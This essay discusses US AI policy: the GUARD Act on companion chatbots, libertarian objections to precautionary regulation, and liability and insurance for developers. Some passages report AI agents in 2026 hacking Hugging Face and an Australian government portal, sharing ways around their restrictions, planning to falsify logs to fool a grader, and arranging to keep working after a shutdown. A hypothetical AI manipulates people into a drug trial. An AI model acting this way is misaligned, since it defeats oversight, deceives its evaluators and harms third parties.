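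### The GUARD Act

The institute and its allies have a bill, the GUARD Act, that would put much of this into law. Senator Josh Hawley introduced it with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal in October 2025. Seven Republicans and thirteen Democrats now sponsor it, including Mike Lee, who is usually wary of federal power, and Tom Cotton, a prominent China hawk.

On April 30, 2026, the Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill by 22 votes to 0 after replacing its whole text. The new version is much narrower but has higher fines. Both versions appear in the U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2026).

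| | As introduced | As the committee amended it |
|---|---|---|
| Who must prove their age | Users of nearly any AI chatbot | Users of AI companions |
| Sexual content offense | Offering a chatbot that risks drawing minors into sexually explicit conduct | Offering a chatbot that engages minors in such conduct or presents it to them erotically |
| Suicide and violence offense | Offering a chatbot that encourages these in anyone | Offering a chatbot that solicits, induces or coerces minors |
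| Notice that the chatbot is not human | At the start and every 30 minutes | At the start of each conversation |
| Maximum fine for each offense | $100,000 | $250,000 |

A company commits either offense only if it knew what its chatbot was doing or recklessly disregarded it. Both offenses apply to all general chatbots, but the age limit applies only to companions. The amended bill defines a companion as a chatbot that simulates a sustained personal relationship or emotional interaction with the user. It must also either (a) show lasting affection or engage with the user's emotional disclosures, or (b) keep up a persistent character and present itself as a sentient being, fictional character or social entity.

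A company offering such a product would have to require an account and freeze every existing account on the day the law took effect, 180 days after enactment. To get back in, users would have to show that they were adults. They could use a government identity document, or the company could rely on age information that a bank, an app store or the maker of the device's operating system had already taken from such a document. Typing in a birth date or sharing an IP address with a verified adult would not be enough. The company would have to repeat the check periodically and lock out anyone it found to be under 18, even if a parent had given permission.

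No chatbot could claim to be human or a licensed professional. The US attorney general could sue for up to $250,000 per violation of the age and disclosure rules, and state attorneys general could seek court orders. State laws at least as protective would remain in force. *The Emerging AI Policy Consensus*, from the Institute for Family Studies, praises this design as the best of American federalism because Congress would build on what the states had learned.

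Representatives Blake Moore, a Utah Republican, and Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, introduced a House version on the day of the committee vote. The Senate bill went on the chamber's calendar on May 11. Moore was still seeking a committee session on the House version, according to a later Western Journal article, *Senators Push Crackdown on AI Chatbots*. Supporters have little time left, because any bill Congress has not passed by the end of its term in January 2027 must be reintroduced.

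### Privacy, speech and the authority of parents

Several parents who spoke for the bill had lost children or seen them harmed. Fox News reports that Megan Garcia told the committee a chatbot had groomed her 14-year-old son, Sewell, posed as a psychotherapist and failed to direct him to help before he died by suicide. Matthew and Maria Raine lost their 16-year-old son, Adam, after months of conversations with ChatGPT, which he had first used for homework. These are the families' accounts, and suicide rarely has a simple cause. But parents could object to a chatbot that sexually grooms a child even if the company that made it had not caused a death.

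It is less certain how common such relationships are. Point of View cites data in which nearly one in five high-school students said they or someone they knew had had a romantic relationship with AI. The share of students personally involved could be far lower, because one student in such a relationship may have dozens of acquaintances who would all answer yes.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, acknowledges that the amendment dealt with some of its broadest concerns, but still opposes the bill because of privacy, online speech and parental choice. To exclude children, a company has to check adults' ages too, so an adult who wants to discuss something embarrassing with an AI companion must first give up some anonymity. Senator Alex Padilla, a California Democrat, voted for the bill but told colleagues he had questions about data security, according to Newsmax's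 *Senate Panel Advances Bill on AI Chatbots for Kids* (2026).

The sponsors answer this concern partly in the bill's text, which would let companies collect only the data they needed, require them to encrypt it in transit, and bar them from selling it or keeping it longer than necessary. Checks through an app store could also spare users from sending a passport to every chatbot company. These rules reduce the risk but cannot remove it, because limits on sharing don't stop thieves and the repeated checks would require companies to keep handling the data.

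The free speech law is unsettled. In 2025 the Supreme Court allowed Texas to require age checks on pornographic websites, in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, but in 2011 it struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. Sexual chatbots resemble the pornographic websites, but a companion that only offers friendship may be closer to the video games. The bill's drafters seem to have foreseen the problem, since they describe protecting children from companions as a "compelling governmental interest", the phrase courts use when deciding whether the government may restrict protected speech.

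The objection about parents is the most awkward for social conservatives, who usually want families rather than the federal government to decide how to raise children. A mother who thought a companion might help her autistic son practice conversation could not let him use one. Senator Ted Cruz's competing bill, written with the Democrat Brian Schatz, would instead require companies to build family accounts that parents manage, according to Axios' *Grieving parents push Congress to crack down on AI chatbots* (2026). The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, also prefers parental controls. Its *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) advises against universal age checks and a ban for all minors, and recommends a "child flag" that would identify young users without making everyone else prove their age.

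Hawley replied that the bereaved families were "all engaged parents" and that people unjustly blame them for the companies' products. His point is serious, because parental controls don't help parents who don't know their child is confiding in a homework tool. But it is a stronger argument for safer defaults and warnings to parents than for a ban that informed parents cannot lift.

Another weakness is the uncertainty over whether ChatGPT, the general assistant Adam Raine used, would count as a companion when a user confides in it. If not, the age limit would not have applied in his case, though his death is one of those the bill's supporters cite most often. If so, a large share of American adults would have to prove their age, and the committee would have narrowed the bill much less than it seems.

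### Peter Thiel and the Antichrist

Some Christians draw the opposite lesson from their faith. Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, has argued that fear of AI could help bring about the rule of the Antichrist, the false savior of Christian prophecy. He made this argument to the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat in June 2025 and in a series of private lectures in San Francisco that autumn.

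Thiel takes the dangers of nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and AI seriously, and he compares them to Armageddon. But he thinks people overlook a second danger, a single government over the whole world. Earlier writers struggled to explain how the Antichrist could gain such power. Thiel thinks the Antichrist would do it by talking constantly about catastrophe and offering to prevent it. Frightened people would accept worldwide control over science in exchange for what Saint Paul calls "peace and safety". On this view, a campaigner who wants to stop AI everywhere is helping to create the controls that a tyrant would need.

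Nobody can test the prophecy, but the political argument does not depend on it. A worldwide ban on advanced AI would have to cover every country with enough chips, and someone would have to find and punish violators. If the equipment became cheap, inspectors might have to watch many people. A government with those powers could abuse them, and dissidents would have no other country to flee to.

The argument is much weaker against smaller measures. Age limits on companion chatbots, lawsuits and state reporting laws do not lead to world government. Even international controls can work without one. Inspectors have monitored nuclear material under the Non-Proliferation Treaty for half a century, and the countries that signed remain independent. Thiel would need to show why AI controls must keep growing, which an analogy with scripture doesn't do.

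Thiel also gives too little attention to the risk that tyranny could arise without a safety treaty. A government or company with far better AI than anyone else could use it to watch and coerce people. Douthat raised a version of this concern with him, suggesting that the Antichrist might use the tools Thiel was building. Thiel replied that he didn't think he was doing that. The fear of concentrated power is a good reason to prefer rules that several institutions can enforce and courts can review, but not a general reason to leave AI developers alone.

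### Child safety and catastrophic risk

Groups that represent parents who want chatbots kept away from their children have increasingly taken up the threat of engineered pathogens too, a concern those parents may not share. The Alliance for a Better Future grew out of earlier fights over children's safety online and now says it wants to protect "children, workers, and the country". Toscano signed the Humans First letter asking that dangerous frontier models require government approval. Faith groups also joined Bannon, labor unions and the Future of Life Institute in a declaration of 34 principles, which Dawn reports include keeping humans in charge of AI.

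The dignity argument makes this step easier, because if people must answer for their actions, they should not hand grave decisions to machines they can't control. Subsidiarity also allows national rules here, since no family or town can protect itself from a pathogen designed elsewhere. Parents who have watched a chatbot company excuse its treatment of children are unlikely to trust its assurances about weapons.

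Legislation has tended to separate the two concerns. The GUARD Act forbids the attorney general to use it to regulate the development or general operation of AI beyond the duties and offenses the bill creates. By August 2026 a second bipartisan bill, the CHATBOT Act, had also cleared the Senate Commerce Committee, according to ITIF (2026). A senator can vote for such bills and tell voters that he has acted on AI without regulating frontier models.

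The White House offered social conservatives a similar bargain. When Trump moved against state AI laws in December 2025, his order exempted child safety, and Sacks gave assurances of the same. The Institute for Family Studies' *The White House Is Wrong* accuses the administration of breaking that promise by opposing HB286, a Republican bill in Utah, which it told legislators was "unfixable". The sponsor had combined two causes in the bill, under which large developers would write plans to protect the public from severe dangers as well as plans to protect children.

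## The libertarian case against precautionary AI regulation

The Utah bill would have made large developers plan for dangers that had not yet appeared. Libertarians presume instead that people may build and use a new technology until someone shows that it does harm. Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the free-market think tank R Street Institute, has defended this presumption as "permissionless innovation" for more than a decade. In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, Thierer (2023) describes it as a general freedom to research and develop new algorithmic capabilities.

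He contrasts it with the precautionary principle, which restricts a technology until a regulator has approved it. In the R Street Institute interview *Bottling Up Innovation, Adam Thierer's Fight for Technological Freedom*, he calls this the "mother, may I" approach. ITIF (2019) defines the principle as putting the burden of proof on innovators, with government limiting a product's use until they show that it won't do harm. With AI, the burden of proof often decides the outcome, because nobody can prove that a general-purpose model is safe, and it is hard to prove that one is dangerous before an accident. In Technology Liberation Front's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), Thierer therefore treats the initial legal default as the crucial issue.

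In Robohub's *Problems with precautionary principle-minded tech regulation & a Federal Robotics Commission* (2014), he wrote that the law should consider innovators "innocent until proven guilty" unless a thorough benefit-cost analysis documents a clear need for immediate restraint. Libertarians have several independent arguments for this presumption.

### What regulators cannot know

Much of the libertarian distrust of regulators rests on the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument about central planning. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) points out that the knowledge an economy runs on never exists in one place. A shipper knows which steamers are leaving half empty, and a manager knows which machine is standing idle. They can't send all of this to a central board, because statistics lump together things that differ in location and quality. Hayek wanted to leave decisions to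 the "man on the spot", who could learn what he needed to know about everyone else from prices. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and manufacturers use less of it, though hardly any of them know the cause.

An official who decides whether a company may release a language model has a similar problem, since the model's value depends on what millions of people would do with it, and no committee could list all those uses beforehand. *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI*, an article in the leading libertarian magazine *Reason*, gives examples of such uses. AI has cut the time public defenders spend reviewing documents by 63 percent. An algorithm from Johns Hopkins University trains AI models to outline a tumor in a minute or two, which takes an unassisted radiologist at least half an hour.

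Steven Greenhut makes a blunter version of the argument in R Street Institute's *Terminators aren't coming for us yet, so chill over AI*. Legislatures struggle to fix the computer system at the Department of Motor Vehicles, he writes, so they can't hope to control "black boxes" that mystify their own creators. Hayek's argument, by contrast, relies on the shipper knowing something that the planner doesn't. If developers don't understand their models either, leaving the decision to them doesn't give it to someone who knows more about the danger.

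Hayek also conceded, in a passage his followers seldom quote, that a body of well-chosen experts might have the best scientific knowledge, although somebody would still have to choose the experts. Whether a model can help a novice make a pathogen is largely a scientific question that depends little on local circumstances. Prices don't help much here, because the people who would die in an epidemic are mostly not the developer's customers. Hayek's argument is therefore much stronger against an agency that approves every use of AI than against a test for a few very dangerous abilities.

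### The costs of saying no

A regulator who approves a harmful product will hear from its victims, but when a regulator delays a useful one, the people it would have saved and their families never learn that the delay harmed them. Libertarians conclude that even well-meaning officials will be too cautious. Thierer describes the hidden costs "of saying no", which include lost products, higher prices, slower growth and fewer jobs.

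The lives lost to precautionary regulation are easiest to see in medicine and transport. Reason points to AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins in hours rather than years and has cut the cost of early drug discovery by 30 to 70 percent. Taylor Barkley of the Abundance Institute, a group that promotes new technology, says AlphaFold exists because researchers could release imperfect models and improve them. Reason also says that more than 40,000 Americans die in car crashes each year and expects automated driving to reduce the number. If it reduced deaths by only a tenth, Hawley's proposal to let only humans drive would lead to about 4,000 avoidable deaths a year.

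Thierer adds that restrictions prevent people from learning by trial and error. He cites the engineer J. Storrs Hall, who argues that regulation ruined the learning curve in nuclear power, nanotechnology and advanced aviation. A country that stops building reactors may burn more coal instead, and coal smoke also kills people.

These examples apply to some proposals more than others. Barkley was objecting to the AI LEAD Act, a bill from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley that would impose strict liability for "unreasonably dangerous" AI of any kind. AlphaFold is a specialized scientific tool, so a testing rule for the largest general-purpose models would probably not have covered it. The hidden harm from such a rule would come from delaying general-purpose models, whose contribution to saving lives is much harder to estimate than a safer car's.

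### Who writes the rules

Public-choice theory, which James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock did most to establish in the 1960s, assumes that officials are self-interested, just as economists assume everyone else is. A company that stands to gain billions from a rule will hire lawyers to influence it, while consumers who may each lose only a few dollars won't bother to attend the hearing. George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation for this reason and shape it to their benefit, a process now known as regulatory capture.

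The AI version of this argument starts with fixed costs. A safety report or an outside examination costs a start-up almost as much as it costs a large company, but the large company can spread the expense over far more revenue. Reason quotes the researcher Jeremy Howard warning that if developers are liable for all harmful uses of a general-purpose tool, only big businesses with large legal teams will build one. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute applies the point to federal security reviews in Instapundit's *America’s AI Regulation Should Be Rooted in Free Enterprise Principles*. He cites Thierer's complaint that informal reviews can delay a model with little public explanation. Pethokoukis thinks a wealthy company can tolerate that uncertainty, but a start-up that gives its models away for others to run can't.

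Anthropic has become the main target of this charge. In September Dario Amodei called for government and industry to "pace the frontier", slowing AI progress enough for safety work to keep up. On November 30 he published principles for legislation, which according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) include mandatory testing, a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves, and government power to block a company's internal training as well as its releases. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* had argued in October, from a conservative rather than a libertarian position, that pacing would favor Anthropic over newcomers. The magazine also questions the independence of outside evaluators, noting that Anthropic will pay one of them, the consulting firm Accenture, $1 billion over five years.

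The industry's behavior only partly fits the theory. If established companies generally expected safety rules to protect them, the industry would not have spent millions to defeat Alex Bores, who championed such rules. Legislators can also exempt small companies. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating only the large businesses that develop the most powerful systems. A start-up would then be exempt until it grew into a serious rival, when the rules might slow it down.

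Amodei's financial interest also doesn't show whether his warnings are true. The Blaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) offers better evidence. In 2019, when Amodei was OpenAI's research director, the company held back the full version of its GPT-2 model because it feared the model would be used for fake news, impersonation and spam. The model now looks primitive. The false alarm is a reason to examine the next warning closely, but it did little harm, because OpenAI released the model later that year.

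### Laws already on the books

Many harmful uses of AI are already crimes. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention identity fraud and the distribution of child sexual abuse material, and Huddleston and DeHaven want policymakers to start with existing laws like those against such crimes. Reason adds that people are responsible for what they do with a tool, and that Hawley would presumably object to making gun manufacturers pay for murders.

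The comparison works when a person is using the tool. Reason's *Don't blame AI labs for what hackers do with their tools* (2026) describes a hacker who attacked South Korean banks using the Chinese model DeepSeek and Anthropic's Claude Code. Hacking a bank was illegal before either tool existed. But nobody told OpenAI's agents to break into Hugging Face, so there was no malicious user to prosecute.

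Tosin Akintola, who wrote the article, thinks existing law can deal with this too. Australian authorities are investigating whether OpenAI broke the country's laws when its agent entered the Medicare portal. In September a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI under a California statute that prohibits knowingly accessing computer systems without authorization. Akintola concludes that AI companies "have been held accountable", but an investigation and a new lawsuit don't yet show that. The word "knowingly" may be a serious obstacle, since software chose the target and a court would have to decide who knew what. Libertarians separately debate whether liability and private audits could fill such gaps.

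Victims also have to find out that they have a claim. In Reason's *OpenAI preaches AI safety. The Australia incident shows what it practices* (2026), Akintola recounts that OpenAI said it discovered the June intrusion in August and then notified the government only by emailing a public mailbox. OpenAI's officials also kept quiet about an earlier incident on a German website until outside researchers found it. A duty to report such incidents would help existing law work without requiring developers to get permission to release a model.

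Some libertarians also criticize existing law. Dean Ball, a former Trump official, writes in Hyperdimensional that it is often confusing, overbroad or outdated, and he especially dislikes letting judges and juries second-guess the design of algorithms. He wants to repeal much of the law that would apply to robots and driverless cars. Thierer responds to people who want new statutes that these can be worse. In Reason, he presents Colorado's AI law as a rushed attempt that left legislators scrambling to correct their mistakes.

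### The state as the dangerous user

Libertarians worry more about what governments will do with AI than about what companies will do with it, because a company can refuse to serve a customer but can't arrest him. They got a striking example of what worries them early in 2026.

Anthropic signed a contract with the Pentagon in June 2024 that restricted use of its model Claude for mass domestic surveillance and for weapons that find and kill people without human involvement. Ball says in Persuasion's *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI* that the Trump administration expanded the contract in July 2025 with basically the same restrictions. Later that year Emil Michael, the undersecretary responsible for research, decided that the restrictions were too onerous. Anthropic would not give up the ones on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and it sued after the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain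 risk, a label the Pentagon usually reserves for firms under foreign control such as China's Huawei.

Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us* (2026) sides with Anthropic in this dispute but rejects both a moratorium on AI and government control of it. It draws on the cypherpunks, activists who spread encryption because they did not trust governments to obey their own privacy rules. Edward Snowden, who exposed mass surveillance by the National Security Agency, similarly advised designing technology for the worst case. Reason recommends building respect for liberty into AI models so that they refuse to help a government that abuses its power.

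Ball fears that security officials will try to keep the best models for themselves, which he calls "the ultimate dystopia". Many libertarians see a licensing office as a danger in itself because it would bring officials closer to doing so. Yet the Pentagon did not need a licensing law to punish Anthropic, because it already had the power to designate suppliers. Minimal AI law would leave that power in place. To restrain the state, libertarians would need new laws that bind it, such as limits on surveillance. Thierer accepts this in at least one area, since he thinks precautionary rules may be necessary for pervasive automated policing with facial recognition.

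### Code, speech and the right to compute

Programmers write code to instruct machines, but they also publish it so that other people can read, criticize and improve it. If code is speech, a rule against publishing a model without official approval resembles a rule requiring a license to print a book, and American courts are deeply suspicious of such rules. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. But in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, because the government may regulate what code does even when the code also expresses ideas. Neither case concerned an AI model, which consists largely of numbers that no person wrote or can read.

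Supporters of "right to compute" laws don't want to wait for the courts. Montana's governor, Greg Gianforte, signed one on April 16, 2025, according to Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025). The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) bases the right on the state constitution's provisions on property and free expression. State or local government restrictions on the private ownership or lawful use of computing resources must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". The act defines those resources broadly, to include hardware, software, algorithms and machine learning.

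The act doesn't displace federal law or protect unlawful uses. Its open-ended list of compelling interests includes fighting fraud, protecting people from harmful deepfakes, and dealing with the nuisances that data centers create. Anyone who uses a critical AI system to control critical infrastructure must also write a reasonable risk management policy, though only after putting the system into operation. The Montana Legislature considered an earlier version that required the ability to disable such a system, but the enacted law dropped that requirement. It names no penalty for failing to write the policy.

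Preventing mass deaths would surely count as a compelling interest, so the act would still allow some state laws on catastrophic risk. But the government would have difficulty showing that a restriction is "demonstrably necessary" when the disaster has never happened. Montana has in effect written Thierer's default into law, with the burden of proof on the government.

### Lives lost to delay, lives lost to catastrophe

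The argument about hidden victims invites a calculation. Suppose that a rule delays advanced AI by one year and that 100,000 people die who would otherwise have lived. Suppose also that a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people on Earth. The rule breaks even on lives if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by

100,000 ÷ 8,000,000,000 = 0.0000125,

which is 0.00125 percentage points, or one chance in 80,000.

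Both inputs are illustrative, but the result holds even if the first changes a lot. If the year's delay causes a million deaths, the rule has to lower the risk by one chance in 8,000 to break even. Even if AI would have prevented all of the roughly 60 million deaths that occur each year, the rule would have to lower the risk by only 0.75 percentage points. Someone who put the chance of disaster at even a small fraction of Amodei's one-in-four estimate would accept the delay if the rule removed much of that risk.

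Deaths caused by delay are therefore not enough reason to reject a safety rule if it lowers the risk of catastrophe at all. But a rule that raised the risk by one in 80,000 would cause 100,000 deaths on average, on top of those caused by delay. Nobody can measure changes that small, so people have to use what they know about governments and technology to argue about whether a rule raises or lowers the risk.

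Libertarians have reasons to expect precautionary regulation to go in the wrong direction. Roger Bate, a critic of Covid policy, writes in *How a Techno-Optimist Became a Grave Skeptic* that institutions reward overconfidence more than humility and rarely surrender emergency powers. In his view, officials treated worst-case models as settled and dissent as a moral failing during the pandemic. An AI regulator that behaved this way might keep enforcing the wrong test after researchers had found a better one. Bate's account is one-sided, and Covid policies varied greatly from place to place, but the incentive he describes is real.

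A precautionary rule can also block defensive uses of AI. Anthropic decided in the spring of 2026 that its Mythos model was too good at hacking for general release. Ball's *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* describes how the company let firms such as JPMorgan Chase, Apple and Microsoft use it to find and repair weaknesses in important software. A ban on training such models would have left those weaknesses for someone else to discover. But Anthropic got this benefit by giving the model to defenders before the public, which was itself a precaution. The episode counts against stopping development altogether and in favor of controlling who gets a powerful model first.

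Thierer objects to pauses because he thinks most countries won't agree to them and no major power will restrict itself while its adversaries advance. But a requirement to isolate agents properly during tests would make American laboratories safer even if no other country adopted it. The libertarian objections are strongest against rules that need worldwide compliance or require officials to foresee every use, and much weaker against rules about how a company secures and tests what it has built.

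### When the first mistake is irreversible

Permissionless innovation relies on learning from harm. When cars crash, for example, engineers add seat belts and courts make careless drivers pay damages. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who helped establish the study of existential risk, argued in 2002 that this method fails when the first serious error could end human history, because nobody would be left to learn from it. Winter and Bullock similarly object in *Radical Optionality* that if governments begin to build their capacity only once the risks are unmistakable, they will probably have missed the chance to respond proportionately.

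Thierer calls Bostrom's work the most important on the subject, but first replies that the failure of trial and error doesn't make the precautionary principle right. He quotes Bostrom's admission that stopping technological development would require nearly ending invention everywhere, which would also be a catastrophe. Thierer also thinks people use "existential" too loosely, and that if campaigners attach it to every harmful application, the public will stop listening when a danger does threaten human survival.

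Neither reply fully answers the objection. As Thierer himself reports, Bostrom favored "limited curtailments" that would slow the most dangerous technologies and speed up those that protect people, rather than a stop to all invention. Careless talk about existential risk also doesn't make the risk smaller.

Thierer goes further on autonomous weapons, allowing that some precautionary regulation may be necessary to avoid a danger that he says everyone would agree is "tangible, irreversible and catastrophic". This exception is important because it means he accepts that irreversible harm can justify restraint in advance. For superintelligence, he still prefers constant communication between countries, professional norms and other informal agreements. He argues that inspectors can track a drone because it is a physical object, while software can be copied and researchers can do some AI work on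 consumer hardware. His point about hardware applies less to frontier models, which developers can't train on consumer machines.

The 2014 exception creates another difficulty for Thierer. If a thorough benefit-cost analysis can justify restraint, the delay calculation suggests that a rule could pass by slightly reducing even a small chance of human extinction. To keep his default, Thierer has to insist on good evidence that the danger exists and that the rule would reduce it. According to R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI*, he thinks experiments should go ahead unless a technology poses a "concrete, near-term threat". That standard protects inventors from rules based on speculation, but it also means that government would act late against any threat that gave little warning.

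Reason's proposal to train models to behave ethically would protect against misuse only if developers can reliably control how their models behave, which is part of what people dispute. For example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face even though OpenAI did not intend them to.

Ball concedes more than the others. He opposes pauses and nearly every other AI law, and he doubts that AI will decide to kill everyone, but he supports rules against catastrophic misuse. He argues that protecting people from mass attack is one of the reasons to have a state, and that the market won't do it alone. If a criminal used Anthropic's model to cause $5 trillion in damage, the company could not pay, since it was worth about $800 billion when he wrote. Liability beyond the company's entire value adds little to its incentive to be careful. Ball still rejects licensing modeled on the Food and Drug Administration,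 because it would concentrate too much power over a technology with too many uses. He would have private institutions oversee safety, acting as intermediaries between the government and the laboratories.

### Libertarians after the incidents of 2026

The summer's incidents affected the tone of libertarian writing more than its conclusions. Liz Wolfe described them with evident concern in Reason's *OpenAI agents gone rogue* (2026). Researchers had found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents on a German programming wiki, sharing answers to an assigned task and ways around their restrictions. In the Hugging Face case, agents had looked into falsifying their logs to keep an automated grader from catching them cheating. Wolfe was struck that agents were now hiding their cheating and arranging for others to continue their work after a shutdown.

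Akintola harshly criticized OpenAI for how slowly the company disclosed the Australian breach, which became public the day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, urged the United Nations to adopt fast incident reporting. Two weeks later Akintola still opposed a federal "power grab". Greenhut cited a British count of 1,664 loss-of-control incidents in 2026 and admitted that a chatbot had made him feel manipulated, but he expected new laws to produce lawsuits and protect large companies without making anyone safer.

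Ball had argued for rules on large AI developers a year before the July attack, so the attack did not convert him. By the spring, Mythos had already led him to conclude that a laissez-faire approach was unlikely to work.

Libertarians can read the incidents as evidence that trial and error works. The harm was modest, outsiders discovered some of what the companies had not disclosed, and at least one court will now consider who was responsible. The incidents also worry people who fear irreversible harm, because OpenAI learned that its restrictions had failed only after its agents were inside someone else's computers. Engineers can learn from small accidents how to prevent larger ones, but the next failure could still be large.

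Ball thinks libertarians who deny catastrophic risk are also making a tactical mistake. He argues that security agencies will want control of dangerous models whatever libertarians say, and that people who dismissed the danger will have little influence over the limits on that control. The summer's opaque federal restrictions on new models followed within months of his warning.

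## Liability, insurance and private audit as alternatives to licensing

Others besides Ball want to restrain the companies that build dangerous models without letting a federal agency decide what they may release. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, wants courts to hold developers liable for the harm they cause and insurers to charge them for the risk. Ball and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield would have private bodies examine developers under government supervision. Hawley, who shares few of Ball's views on markets, has also taken up liability, in a bill aimed at companies whose AI agents hack.

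### Negligence and strict liability

A victim who sues for negligence must prove that the company owed her a duty of care and that its failure to take reasonable precautions caused her an injury the law recognizes. Keith (2026) reports in *Panel* that experts at a congressional event in October thought these traditional rules could be a starting point for cases about AI agents.

With AI, the failure to take precautions may be the hardest part of a negligence claim to prove. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, draws a comparison with car accidents. A court will ask whether the driver was drunk or speeding, but not whether he needed such a large vehicle or should have made the trip at all. Similarly, a developer that did the usual training and safety tests would probably escape liability if a criminal got around its safeguards, even if its engineers knew they were weak. The court would be unlikely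 to ask whether the company should have released the model.

Under strict liability, the victim doesn't have to prove carelessness. Someone who blasts rock with dynamite or keeps a pet tiger must pay for the injuries that result, even if they were careful, because the activity is abnormally dangerous. Weil wants courts to apply the same rule to the development of powerful AI systems that nobody fully understands. The victim would still have to show that the AI caused the harm and that the harm was a foreseeable result of the danger.

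Weil agrees with libertarians that regulators are badly placed to write detailed safety rules, since developers know far more about their own systems. Negligence gives a developer a reason to do what the rest of the industry does, while strict liability gives it a reason to do whatever prevents harm, which may include waiting until safety techniques improve. Weil thinks useful products would still reach the market at roughly the same pace, because customers would pay enough to cover the expected harm. But a developer rarely collects the full value of what it makes. If an AI model helps find a cheap cure, most of the benefit goes to patients, yet the developer would have to pay for all the harm. Strict liability could therefore delay some products whose benefits exceed their risks.

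Product liability lies between these rules. A manufacturer can owe damages even if it took care, but the victim must show that the product was defective. Courts are beginning to apply this rule to AI. In 2025 a federal court in Florida let product liability claims go forward against the maker of Character.AI, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). The AI LEAD Act, Sen. Josh Hawley's earlier bill with Dick Durbin, would settle whether product liability applies to AI by classifying AI systems as products, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Hawley's office.

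### The company that cannot pay

Liability works by making a company fear the bill, and no company can lose more than it has. Suppose that a model has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected loss to society is

0.01 × $1,000 billion = $10 billion.

If the company is worth $100 billion, a catastrophe will bankrupt it, but its owners will lose only that $100 billion. Their expected loss is

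0.01 × $100 billion = $1 billion.

Now suppose a $3 billion precaution would remove the danger. Society should want this precaution, since it prevents an expected $10 billion of damage. The owners would spend $3 billion to save themselves $1 billion, so they will refuse. Strict liability doesn't change their decision, because it makes the company liable more often but doesn't increase the amount it can pay.

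A company worth $800 billion, as Anthropic was when Ball wrote about the problem, would face an expected loss of $8 billion and would buy the precaution. The incentive is therefore weakest for small developers, which libertarians most want to protect from regulation. But even the largest company could not pay for the worst catastrophes, and human extinction would leave no one to bring a lawsuit. Weil writes in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large for compensation to be feasible.

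### Compulsory insurance

One fix is to require developers to buy insurance before they release a model. In a talk that Harvard College (2026) advertised in February, Weil proposed insurance requirements that would increase with a model's dangerous capabilities. A public authority would estimate how much damage the model could do and set the minimum coverage. Insurers would then examine the developer and decide what to charge.

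If the company in the example had to buy $500 billion of cover, a fair premium would be 1 percent of that, or $5 billion, before the insurer's costs and profit. The company would now take the $3 billion precaution, because it would remove the risk and therefore the premium. Insurers could also refuse to cover a reckless developer, which would then be unable to release its model. This is close to licensing, but several competing insurers would make the decision, and they would lose customers if they were too strict or money if they were too lenient.

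This only works if insurers can judge the risk. Car insurers have records of millions of accidents, but nobody has comparable records of AI catastrophes. If the insurer in the example put the risk at 0.1 percent, it would charge only $500 million, and the company would again refuse the precaution. The experts at Keith's panel also pointed out that AI changes quickly and that different companies' systems may share the same weaknesses. A single flaw could then produce claims against many developers at once and bankrupt their insurers.

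The panel discussed a model from nuclear power, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which combines insurance with a limit on what plant operators can owe. Weil opposes copying the limit because, although it makes sense as a way to get money to victims, it weakens the incentive to prevent accidents. If Congress capped liability at $20 billion, the developer's expected loss in the example would fall from $1 billion to $200 million.

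Compulsory insurance still requires a regulator to estimate the worst damage a model could do, but not to decide how the developer should prevent it.

### Damages for near misses

Weil's other fix is to have courts add punitive damages when an AI system causes a small harm that could easily have been an enormous one, to account for the larger risk. He imagines a system that runs a drug trial, struggles to recruit volunteers, and manipulates people into taking part. Some of them suffer serious side effects and sue. A court can compensate them for their injuries, but the injuries are also evidence that the developer released a system that would deceive and coerce people, and a more capable system might have waited for a chance to do something worse.

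How well this works depends on how often near misses occur. In the example, courts would have to make the company expect to pay $10 billion in total. The table shows how much they would have to charge for each near miss if the chance of catastrophe is still 1 percent.

| Near misses for every catastrophe | Near misses the company should expect | Damages needed for each |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | $1 billion |
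| 10 | 0.1 | $100 billion |
| 1 | 0.01 | $1 trillion |

The company could pay $1 billion each time, but a $100 billion award would take everything it had, and it could never pay $1 trillion. If each life counts as $10 million, the deaths of 8 billion people are a loss of $80 quadrillion, or 800,000 times what the company is worth. Damages could cover that loss only if there were 800,000 near misses for every extinction. Weil accepts this limit and writes that if warning shots turn out to be rare, the country may need to require approval before release as a backstop, as the Food and Drug Administration does for drugs.

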